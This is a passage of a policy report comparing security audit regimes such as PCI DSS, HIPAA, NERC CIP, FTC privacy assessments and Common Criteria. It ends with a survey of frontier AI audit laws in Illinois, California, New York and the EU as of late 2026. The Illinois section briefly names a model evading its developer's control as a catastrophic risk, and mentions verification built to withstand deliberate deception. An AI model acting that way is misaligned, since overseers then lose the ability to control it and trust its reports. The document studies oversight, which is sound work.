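Compliance among Level 2 merchants quadrupled in the year before their fines began, insideARM reported. Level 3 merchants had an easier task because a questionnaire and scans cost less than an on-site audit, yet by 2015 their compliance rate was 26 points below Level 2's in Visa's table. The 2007 figures are weaker evidence that fines made the difference. Digital Transactions reported Level 3 compliance at 54%, only eight points behind Level 2, and Level 2 was at about 44% on the stricter count that includes merchants with extra time. Level 3 also had more than three times as many merchants as Level 2 in 2015, which could explain some of the later gap.

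HIPAA audits had almost no consequences. The HHS Office of Inspector General had recommended that HHS make sure organisations correct the faults its audits find. In July 2026 it closed that recommendation as unimplemented and the other three as implemented.

CMMC had a severe penalty, the loss of defence contracts, but the Pentagon moved the date. When the Pentagon suspended outside assessments, the head of one IT services firm told Alspach (2026, *CMMC*) that contractors' "knee-jerk reaction" was to think they no longer had to comply. Most firms in Redspin's survey were carrying on with compliance, but contractors will probably give less weight to the next date.

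The supply of auditors limits how fast audit regimes can mature. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) compared European and Canadian audit rules for biofuels, food and data privacy, and concluded that regulators cannot assume competent audit firms will be available. CMMC is an example, with 1,100 assessors for perhaps 76,000 firms. But a shortage can't explain the slow uptake of GDPR certification. Luxembourg had an accredited certifier from October 2022 and three by February 2026, and they had few clients. Section 404 and SOC 2 avoided a shortage because licensed accountants could do the work, and Visa avoided one at first by letting anyone audit. Looser entry rules let audits start sooner but make them somewhat less consistent.

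The number of organisations covered matters at least as much, and it makes PCI DSS look quicker to mature. Visa's figure of 6.5 years covers only 326 merchants. Nobody has established when a working practice was in place for the roughly five million small merchants, so if the comparison included all merchants, PCI DSS would count as unfinished, like HIPAA.

According to Rinker, HHS spread the 115 pilot audits over four size classes, with 26 in the largest, for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue or assets, and 36 in the smallest. HHS could have started with the largest organisations, as Visa did, but the spread was sensible for a pilot because HHS needed to learn about clinics as well as insurers. No class then went on to regular audits. At the pilot's price of about $80,000 an audit, auditing 326 large organisations every year would have cost about $26 million a year, nearly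 three times the whole KPMG contract but far less than the $66 billion that auditing everyone would cost.

HHS never had the $26 million either. Its civil rights office told the inspector general in 2013 that Congress had appropriated no money for a permanent programme, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Did Not Meet All Federal Requirements*. Who pays for audits may help explain why some regimes developed a working practice. In all four that did (PCI DSS, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and section 404), the audited organisation pays, so the regime can grow without a larger public budget. Applicants also pay for GDPR certification, which has hardly grown, so this arrangement isn't enough by itself, but no regime here has reached routine audits on public money.

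### Whether a mandate speeds things up

The main argument that mandates shortened the timelines is that they create demand for assessments. Few merchants would have paid for one voluntarily in 2007, and the rise in compliance among Level 2 merchants from 15% to 62% in a year is hard to explain without Visa's deadline, even if the TJX breach also frightened them. Demand then brings in auditors. The Pentagon had over 110 authorised firms before it required any outside assessments, and those firms had issued about 2,000 certificates to contractors who expected to need them. A mandate can also bring money to develop the audit method. HHS published the HIPAA protocol just over a year after signing a $9.2 million contract with KPMG. In the six years before the contract, the Security Rule was binding but nobody produced a federal method.

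The writing times only partly support the argument that mandates don't shorten the time it takes to write criteria. On this view, experts have to agree on what to require, try it out and deal with objections, and a statute doesn't make them agree sooner.

| Criteria or method | Written under a mandate? | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 audit standard | Yes | July 2002 to March 2004 | 1.6 |
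| Luxembourg's GDPR-CARPA criteria | Yes | June 2018 to May 2022 | 3.9 |
| California audit rules | Yes | November 2020 to September 2025 | 4.9 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Yes | August 1996 to February 2003 | 6.5 |
| British specification behind ISO 27001 | No | 1991 to February 1998 | About 7 |
| SOC 2 criteria | No | 1997 to 2011 | About 14 |

The writers with a mandate finished sooner in every case. I would not read much into the size of the gap, though...

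## Whether mandates distorted the audits

Standard-writers who worked under a mandate finished their criteria sooner, but the mandate may also have made the audits worse. Critics of compulsory audits make four complaints that evidence can test. Standard-writers may pick criteria because they are easy to check, whether or not they cover the main risks. Companies may put their effort into passing the audit instead of improving security. Auditors may go easy on the clients who choose and pay them. A standard with legal force may also be so hard to revise that companies have to follow advice that experts have dropped.

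Finding one of these problems in a compulsory audit doesn't show that compulsion caused it, because voluntary audits might have the same problem. Few researchers have compared the two directly, so most of the answer has to come from comparing separate studies of each.

### What perfect compliance leaves out

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues asked in *Compliance Cautions* (2020) how secure an organisation would be if it followed a standard to the letter and did nothing more. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of security experience, read three American standards line by line: PCI DSS version 3.2, part of NERC CIP (the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's cybersecurity rules for the electric grid), and a standard that protects federal tax records held by government agencies.

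The researchers worked separately before comparing notes. They found 148 issues that would remain under perfect compliance and sorted them by root cause.

| | Tax records | Payment cards | Power grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 309 | 851 | 79 | 1,239 |
| Issues | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |
| Issues per 100 requirements | 26 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Issues of high or extremely high risk | 15 | 8 | 5 | 28 |
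| *Root cause* | | | | |
| Under-defined process | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| Data vulnerability | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Ambiguous specification | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Unenforceable control | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An under-defined process leaves out details that an organisation needs to act securely. For example, the tax standard calls for a check on every third piece of destroyed storage media, however much data each piece held. A data vulnerability is an instruction that would expose data if followed. Under the same standard, technicians could restore a system from a backup without checking whether an intruder had infected it. An ambiguous specification, such as a duty to review access policies after a "significant change", has more than one reasonable reading. An unenforceable control is one that nobody could apply as written, such as requiring guards and badge checks for staff who work from home.

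About two thirds of the issues come from instructions that lack detail or are too vague. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that mandates produce rigid lists of trivial checks. But vague wording does more damage when an auditor works through a standard line by line, because any interpretation of a line may pass. NIST says nobody should use compliance documents this way, yet all four experts who reviewed the findings had seen auditors do it.

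A few issues fit the complaint that mandates distorted the audits. For example, PCI DSS had extra checks for companies that used certain kinds of wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company without these tools had fewer checks to fail. The researchers rated this as a low risk.

The four experts had time to review only 49 of the issues, about half of them from the two most serious categories. They confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. Two officials at New York City's cyber agency confirmed 17 of 20 issues in the tax standard, and a payment-card expert confirmed 18 of 20. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid rules, confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other grid standards cover some of the gaps. The New York officials rejected one issue because the city encrypts whole tax records, which the standard doesn't call for. Organisations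 often do more than a standard requires, so the 148 issues probably overstate how exposed they are.

Stevens and colleagues did not examine a voluntary standard, so their results can't show whether mandates lead to worse criteria. The results do allow a rough check on whether harsher penalties go with worse criteria. The tax standard carries no fines, while a utility that breaks the grid rules can be fined $1 million a day, yet the two standards had almost the same number of issues per 100 requirements.

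Criteria that no law dictates can also miss the main risk. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for testing devices that protect cryptographic keys, and banks buy devices that have passed it. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the IBM 4758, which earned the highest FIPS 140 rating. The device had layers of tamper-detecting mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays, but the evaluation did not cover the IBM program that controlled which keys could leave it.

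An attacker with access to that program could get around the hardware. The device supported old 56-bit keys, which a computer in 2001 could find in two days by trying every possibility. The attacker had the device make two of these short keys, worked out both, and joined them into one 112-bit key. The device accepted this as a strong key and would use it to encrypt its other keys for export. Because the attacker knew both halves, they could decrypt every exported key. Testers had examined the casing thoroughly, but the banks depended on the whole system.

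Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) describes the same habit under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for testing security products. Vendors write the requirements for a class of product to cover what they can do easily. For example, they might submit a device's startup code for testing but leave out most of its operating system. Vendors have a similar incentive whether or not their sector requires certified products.

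### Effort spent on passing

US electric utilities have had to follow the NERC CIP standards since 2008. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), interviewed 22 people who had implemented, audited or written these standards, with 15 years' experience on average. All of them said preparing for an audit took a great deal of time. One recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours just gathering evidence, a year's work for one employee. Sixteen said some utilities take people off operations and maintenance to prepare for audits, and ten thought the security value did not justify the effort.

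Nine described mock audits. One consultant plays a hostile auditor, then an overly friendly one who tempts staff into saying too much. This trains staff well for an audit but doesn't make the grid safer.

Fourteen participants said the rules allow no errors. A utility that had to assess 5,000 software patches in a year and handled 99.9% of them on time would still have five violations to report. One participant called the patching rule, which works on a 35-day cycle, probably the biggest waste of time in the standards, because staff have to sort security patches from ordinary ones and document the result.

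These complaints deserve somewhat less weight because 19 of the 22 participants had worked on the utilities' side of compliance, and the researchers asked mainly about difficulties. Utilities would also have to prepare for audits even if they were voluntary, as companies do for SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

However, the fines discourage some utilities from looking for their own faults. The grid expert who advised Stevens and colleagues said that a utility that takes extra precautions may discover violations it would otherwise have missed, and can be fined even if it reports them itself. Utilities are also reluctant to send their logs to a central system, partly because that system would be one more device an auditor could penalise them for. Even so, 12 of the 22 people whom Sahin and colleagues interviewed thought the penalties were too weak to ensure compliance, and 17 considered penalties essential.

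Companies settled for the pass mark under an older American scheme, the Orange Book (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). The US Defense Department published it in 1983 as a set of criteria for testing the security of commercial computer systems. Its classes ran from C1 and C2, which ordinary commercial systems could hope to reach, up to A1, which required a formally verified design. Its developers expected vendors to pass at C2 and then build more secure systems.

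Few mandates distorted the audits. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed about three evaluations a year from 1984 to 1990 and seven a year from 1991 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Most of these were at C2 or B1, the class above it. But the mandate probably did not cause vendors to settle for these classes. The last major vendor to attempt a high-security evaluation gave up in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product, and Lipner suggests that officials turned to C2 partly because the higher classes had attracted so few products.

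Hospitals provide the most direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory spending. In *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, Kwon and Johnson modeled how different factors affected the rate of security failures over time. Their data covered 2,386 US hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Hospitals that invested before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one. Outside regulatory pressure weakened the benefit of investing early, so voluntary spending did more good than compulsory spending.

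A likely reason is that hospitals choosing to buy a safeguard know which weakness they want to fix, while those buying under pressure may just want to satisfy the regulator. But regulators may press hardest on badly run hospitals, which would benefit less from any investment, and that would produce the same result without any distortion.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied US hospitals, where the law sets a minimum for security, and distinguished those that adopt security measures symbolically from those that adopt them in substance. Having more security technology did not in itself mean fewer breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018). Hospitals with better technology may notice breaches that others miss, so the finding doesn't prove the technology was useless.

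### Auditors and the clients who pay them

The FTC often makes companies that settle privacy cases hire an outside assessor. Its 2011 and 2012 orders against Google and Facebook required assessments every two years for 20 years. A senior FTC official said at the time that auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, read the public versions of the reports and found much less. Google's assessor checked seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its employees. Almost any large company could pass this test, even one breaking its promises to users.

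Gray blames the accountants' attestation model because it starts from management's claims. She quotes a security expert who compares it to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. The comparison is fair, but I think the problem was less attestation than who chose the claims. An accountant can test a claim properly, as a good SOC 2 auditor does, but the FTC let companies choose claims that were hardly worth testing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that a company could even change the standard from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did, and that written policies often counted as evidence. Gray worked from heavily redacted reports, so the assessors may have done more than the public can see.

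Hoofnagle's *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* examines the reports on Google and TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras, and concludes that many policymakers mistake these assessments for formal audits. This confusion also matters outside the United States, because foreign regulators rely on the FTC to supervise companies that serve their citizens.

Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who represented Google in the FTC's 2011 investigation, defended the assessments in Axios' *privacy smokescreen* (2019). He argued that companies take the processes seriously because failures can lead to dismissals and prosecutions, and that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly. The second argument is good, but it better supports auditing a few products thoroughly each year than checking seven general points.

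The FTC later tightened its terms for Facebook. Under a 2019 agreement, the FTC has to approve the assessor, according to *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021). The first report went to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board. Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer, wrote that the agreement had improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy, though he had an interest in saying so. The new terms show that a regulator can use a mandate to take some control of the audit away from the client.

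Product testing moved in the opposite direction. Under the Orange Book, the US National Security Agency did the evaluations at taxpayers' expense. European governments then created a scheme in which the vendor chose and paid a licensed laboratory, and the Common Criteria adopted that model. Anderson reports that vendors shopped for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. A government could in theory withdraw a lax laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. They also report that strict laboratories complained of losing business.

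The researchers also describe the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal that its vendor advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case and use a paperclip to pick up customers' PINs. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had tested the terminal, and nobody would give them the report. A British banking body had arranged the evaluation without involving the government agency that issues the certificates, so no official had reviewed the laboratory's work.

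Conflicts like these could come from the mandate or from the client paying the auditor. The best evidence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many industrial plants to commission an audit every year. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there and published the results in 2013. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

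Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited later cut their pollution. Both groups of plants were under the same mandate, so the mandate alone can't explain the false reports. The researchers changed who paid the auditors and introduced repeat measurements at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

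Voluntary schemes have the same weakness. In the 2000s the economist Ben Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, judging by a database of website safety tests. He attributed this to adverse selection, since a seal that is easy to get is most valuable to sites that have trouble winning trust by other means. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements seemed to have some positive value. The disputes about copied SOC 2 reports also arose in a market with no legal mandate.

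A mandate can still make matters worse by adding companies that only want a report to file. But SOC 2 customers create the same demand for cheap reports, so the pressure arises whenever someone requires proof that nobody reads closely.

### Rules that fall behind

Sixteen of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said detailed rules can lead to insecure practice if nobody updates them. The grid standards require passwords to have at least eight characters, including three types of character, and to be changed regularly. One participant pointed out that these requirements exclude the long, simple passphrases that security experts now recommend.

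A new grid standard can take two to four years to come into force. Volunteers with full-time jobs draft it, and 20 people have to find dates when enough of them can meet. Some also have interests to protect. One participant had seen people from small utilities join a drafting team just to keep facilities like their own out of the standard.

The tax standard is the clearest case of a mandate making security worse. Forty of its 81 issues were in one section, which the US tax agency had copied from older versions of NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice. The copied section still required users to change their passwords periodically, which encourages them to write them down near their desks. An organisation not bound by the standard could have followed the newer advice.

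Reporting the problem was also hard. Stevens and colleagues tried to reach the tax agency nine times over three months and got only automatic replies. The group working on PCI DSS version 4 said it had already adopted their recommendation on network segmentation. The grid expert promised to raise their findings in future revisions, which were years away.

Slow testing can have the same effect as slow drafting. Orange Book evaluations could take two or three years, so the approved products were always out of date. The Common Criteria had trouble with products that receive monthly security patches, because a certificate covers the version the laboratory tested. According to Anderson's chapter, only the payment industry's standards could accommodate such updates.

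Voluntary standards sometimes change more slowly than mandatory ones. The PCI council has revised its mandatory standard far more often than ISO has revised ISO 27001. Anderson's chapter gives a similar example from the insurance industry, which pays for many burglaries and so has good reason to keep its tests current. In 2000 a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but not tested it against bumping, which opens a lock by striking a specially cut key. By 2010 bumping had become a major threat. Some laboratories, such as those in Germany, were willing to withdraw certificates as attacks improved, but American ones seemed reluctant, perhaps because they feared lawsuits.

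How quickly a standard changes therefore seems to depend more on who owns it than on whether it is compulsory. A law does add steps, as the long wait for a new HIPAA security rule shows, but a regulator can also speed up the process. Eight participants mentioned that the federal energy regulator had ordered a grid standard on monitoring internal networks, which they said took about a year to develop. One of them worried that people did not yet understand how much it would require of utilities.

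### What the mandates improved

The same studies contain good evidence for mandates, mostly among organisations that had done little before. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to separate compliance from actual protection. Compliance with mandates such as HIPAA went with better protection of patient data among the worst hospitals, according to Kroll's (2014) summary, but made no difference in hospitals with more mature security. Kroll sells security services and the data came from its own surveys, but the pattern is plausible because a basic list of requirements helps a clinic with no security plan much more than a large hospital with its own experts.

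The grid interviews support the same conclusion. All 22 participants, including those who complained most about the paperwork, accepted that the standards give utilities a baseline. Seven said that small utilities need detailed instructions because they can't design their own solutions, whereas large ones would rather decide for themselves. The prescriptive style that frustrates engineers at large utilities may therefore be the most useful part of the standards for small ones.

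Mandated testing also gave vendors and governments a common vocabulary. The Orange Book classes let a buyer ask for a C2 system and expect certain features, such as controls on which users can open a file. Most major vendors sought C2 evaluations, and those features are common today, although Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. The Common Criteria extended the shared terms internationally. By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations under the scheme and nine more accepted the results.

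Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, still thinks its costs outweighed its benefits. Vendors spent heavily on documents that helped evaluators but not developers, and researchers spent years on features that customers never used. In 2014 the American body that had taken over the evaluations concluded that broad testing of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the sixty-year effort to set security standards and test against them "at best a partial success", but also the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found.

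Some of the harm mandates cause looks fixable without repealing them. Fourteen of the grid participants favoured longer gaps between audits for utilities with good records, which would cut preparation time and reward actual performance. Stevens and colleagues suggest some protection from penalties for organisations that report and fix their own faults. That would remove the grid utilities' reason not to look for faults, though a regulator would have to stop companies from using it to excuse faults they had known about for years.

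## Where frontier AI auditing stands in late 2026

Frontier AI developers still mostly check their own safety work, much as defence contractors did before CMMC. Illinois will require them to undergo yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028. No other US state requires this, and the Illinois law does not assign any agency to write the audit criteria.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large AI developers, and Illinois added an audit requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The earlier laws rely on documents that developers write about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

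The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing used to refine a model counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold, so a company that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 4 × 10²⁵ for refinement would exceed that threshold.

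Few companies qualify. When New York considered a bill with the same computing threshold, MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) predicted that it would apply to few companies besides OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty starts. For example, if its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and the duty would start on 1 April.

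Each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and handles the risks of using its own models internally.

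The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties and the related disclosure rules. The report must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework.

Most of the criteria therefore come from the company being audited. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 80. An auditor can check the test dates against the release dates, and can report a deviation if the company released a model that scored 85. But the act sets no thresholds, so the auditor has little basis for failing a company that chose 80 when 50 would have been safer. The FTC's assessors had a similar problem when companies chose the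 claims to be tested. Illinois has improved on that arrangement, because the act lists the subjects a framework must cover and anyone can read the framework and criticise a weak promise.

Companies also have a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small for companies this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a first violation, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

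### How the Illinois auditor is supposed to work

The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but defines neither term. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. An AI auditor could borrow the rules on planning, evidence and professional judgement, but they don't cover how to tell whether a developer tested a model properly. An accounting firm might instead use the attestation standards it already follows for SOC 2, while a technical laboratory might follow good practice in its own field, and both could argue that they had complied.

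The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody has to approve the auditor in advance. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron, though a court might decide that a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

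The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and keeping material. These limits are sensible for files that could help someone steal a model, but they may leave the auditor with little evidence to show anyone who later wants to check its work.

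Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must justify them as far as those concerns allow. Even if the state asks for the report, it is entitled only to a redacted version. The public should still learn more than it does from SOC 2 reports or California's cybersecurity audits, which companies don't have to publish.

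The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or after. The duties to have a framework and to be audited begin on the same day, so an auditor hired that January would have no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. However, the developers will have had frameworks for some time, because California already requires them and New York will from January 2027.

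### California regulates the auditors

California does not require audits of frontier developers, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who might conduct them. CIO Dive reported that day that companies could already seek independent testing voluntarily.

The final text of California's SB 813 (CalMatters, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The criteria will cover matters such as expertise, independence and conflicts of interest, but won't specify how safe an AI system must be. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated organisations could assess the same model in quite different ways.

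According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum set based on Californian law and an advanced set for systems that did substantially better. The final law has no such commission, and the agency's task no longer includes writing those standards.

The final law is also less useful to developers than an earlier draft, which would have created a presumption in injury lawsuits that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Now an audit is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. Nobody has to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit to develop or run AI in the state, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still use it to reassure customers, but GDPR certification offered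 a similar benefit and few organisations used it.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. An earlier draft would have started enrolment two years sooner.

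Registration requires less of an auditor than accreditation would. The auditor lists its certifications, describes its services and submits the procedure it follows, and the agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules, but the law doesn't require it to inspect their work routinely.

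The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company. It must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, whereas Illinois lets a developer forbid the auditor from keeping copies. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

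Licensed accountants have an easier route because they can satisfy the state's reporting and independence rules by following their profession's own, including the AICPA's attestation standards. That gives firms that perform SOC 2 audits a head start, although the profession's code also requires them to be competent in any work they accept.

It is unclear whether an audit under the Illinois act would require registration in California. The definition refers only to "state law", but auditors must list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that California's legislature meant only its own laws.

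### New York, and the duties that legislators dropped

New York does not require an audit. The original bill for its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included yearly audits. A coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, cited them among the measures it said would slow innovation and hurt newer developers. Legislators removed the audits before the bill passed in June 2025, as MultiState reported at the time. Some accounts, including eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, mistakenly list third-party audits among the passed bill's requirements.

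Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could probably meet the second requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) concludes that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law".

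California dropped an audit requirement from its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. In July, a State Assembly committee had added annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The requirement was gone by September, and a later Assembly analysis lists its removal among the changes made to address opposition. Illinois chose to start its audits in 2028, two years before California's would have begun.

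New York may yet require yearly third-party verification under a bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May, with a version in the New York State Assembly (2026) in July. The bill is better designed than the Illinois act in several ways. The verifier itself would publish the summary, identify where a framework is too vague to assess, and judge whether the developer's redactions were justified. A state office would have until 1 July 2028 to adopt rules for accrediting verifiers, and from 2029 developers could use only accredited ones.

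### The European Union and Congress

The EU comes closer to requiring outside tests than outside audits. Its AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and to reduce the risks. It presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, but it weakens the demand that might draw more evaluators into the field. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help.

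In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver technical standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed that date. These standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so they would have been of limited help to an auditor of a frontier developer even if they had arrived on time.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Because the government would do the testing, the programme might not replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document only if it requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's own.

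### What an auditor could use

An auditor preparing for 2028 can draw on several documents, none of them written for the Illinois act.

The most developed standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which applies ISO 27001's approach to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the bodies that certify organisations against it. An Illinois auditor could use 42001 to examine a developer's internal controls. But the standard is meant for any organisation that makes or uses AI, including a bank with a customer-service chatbot, and it does not specify how capable a model must be at designing pathogens before the developer has to act. A certificate could also cover only part of the developer's company.

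SOC 2's current criteria contain nothing specific to AI. They could still help with protecting unreleased models, one of the ten subjects in an Illinois framework, because that is largely ordinary information security. The AICPA's proposed revision adds some optional advice on AI and, if approved, would take effect one day before the Illinois duty begins.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI models, including the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and what it can disclose. Evaluating a model is a different job from auditing its developer. An evaluator might ask a model for help making a nerve agent and grade the answers. An auditor would check that the developer arranged such a test before release, gave the testers proper access and responded to the results as its framework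 promised. AEF-1 could help the auditor judge whether the testers' access was adequate.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, similar to the outside tests that developers already commission |
| 2 | A deeper examination with more access to non-public information about the company |
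| 3 | Longer and more intrusive verification, leaving less to the company's word |
| 4 | Continuous verification meant to withstand deliberate deception, strong enough to support an international treaty |

They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels still need technical work. The scale would let a reader compare the depth of two audits, but it doesn't define what counts as a pass. The Illinois act does not mention the levels. Its access rules might support a Level 2 audit, but a developer and an undemanding auditor could agree on much less access and still argue that the auditor had seen everything "reasonably necessary".

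### Frontier AI on the seven milestones

The table shows where frontier AI stood in December 2026, counting from the Illinois act.

| Milestone | Status | Date or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Duty adopted | Met | July 2026 |
| Duty binding | Dated | 1 January 2028 |
| Criteria published | Missing | Each developer's framework serves instead |
| Audit method published | Missing | The act refers to undefined auditing standards |
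| Auditors qualified | Partly dated | Californian designation criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029; Illinois has no approval scheme |
| Audits routine | Not yet possible | A second yearly round could not start before 2029 |
| Auditors inspected | Missing | California can investigate complaints from 2029 |

I have marked the criteria milestone as missing because the published frameworks differ between companies and each company can rewrite its own. After a material change, a company only has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The frameworks could arguably still count as criteria, since an auditor can judge a company against them.

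Illinois auditors can start work on the day California's designation criteria are due, so no designated organisation is likely to exist by then. California's registry may open a year later. A developer that wants a reputable auditor in January 2028 will have to judge the candidates' competence on its own.

### Whether the laws have come too early

Industry groups argue that states are requiring audits, or regulating auditors, before there are standards to audit against. The trade association NetChoice objected that no recognised standards or certified auditors existed for the Illinois bill, according to the blog AnIntent. A California Chamber of Commerce representative called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal.

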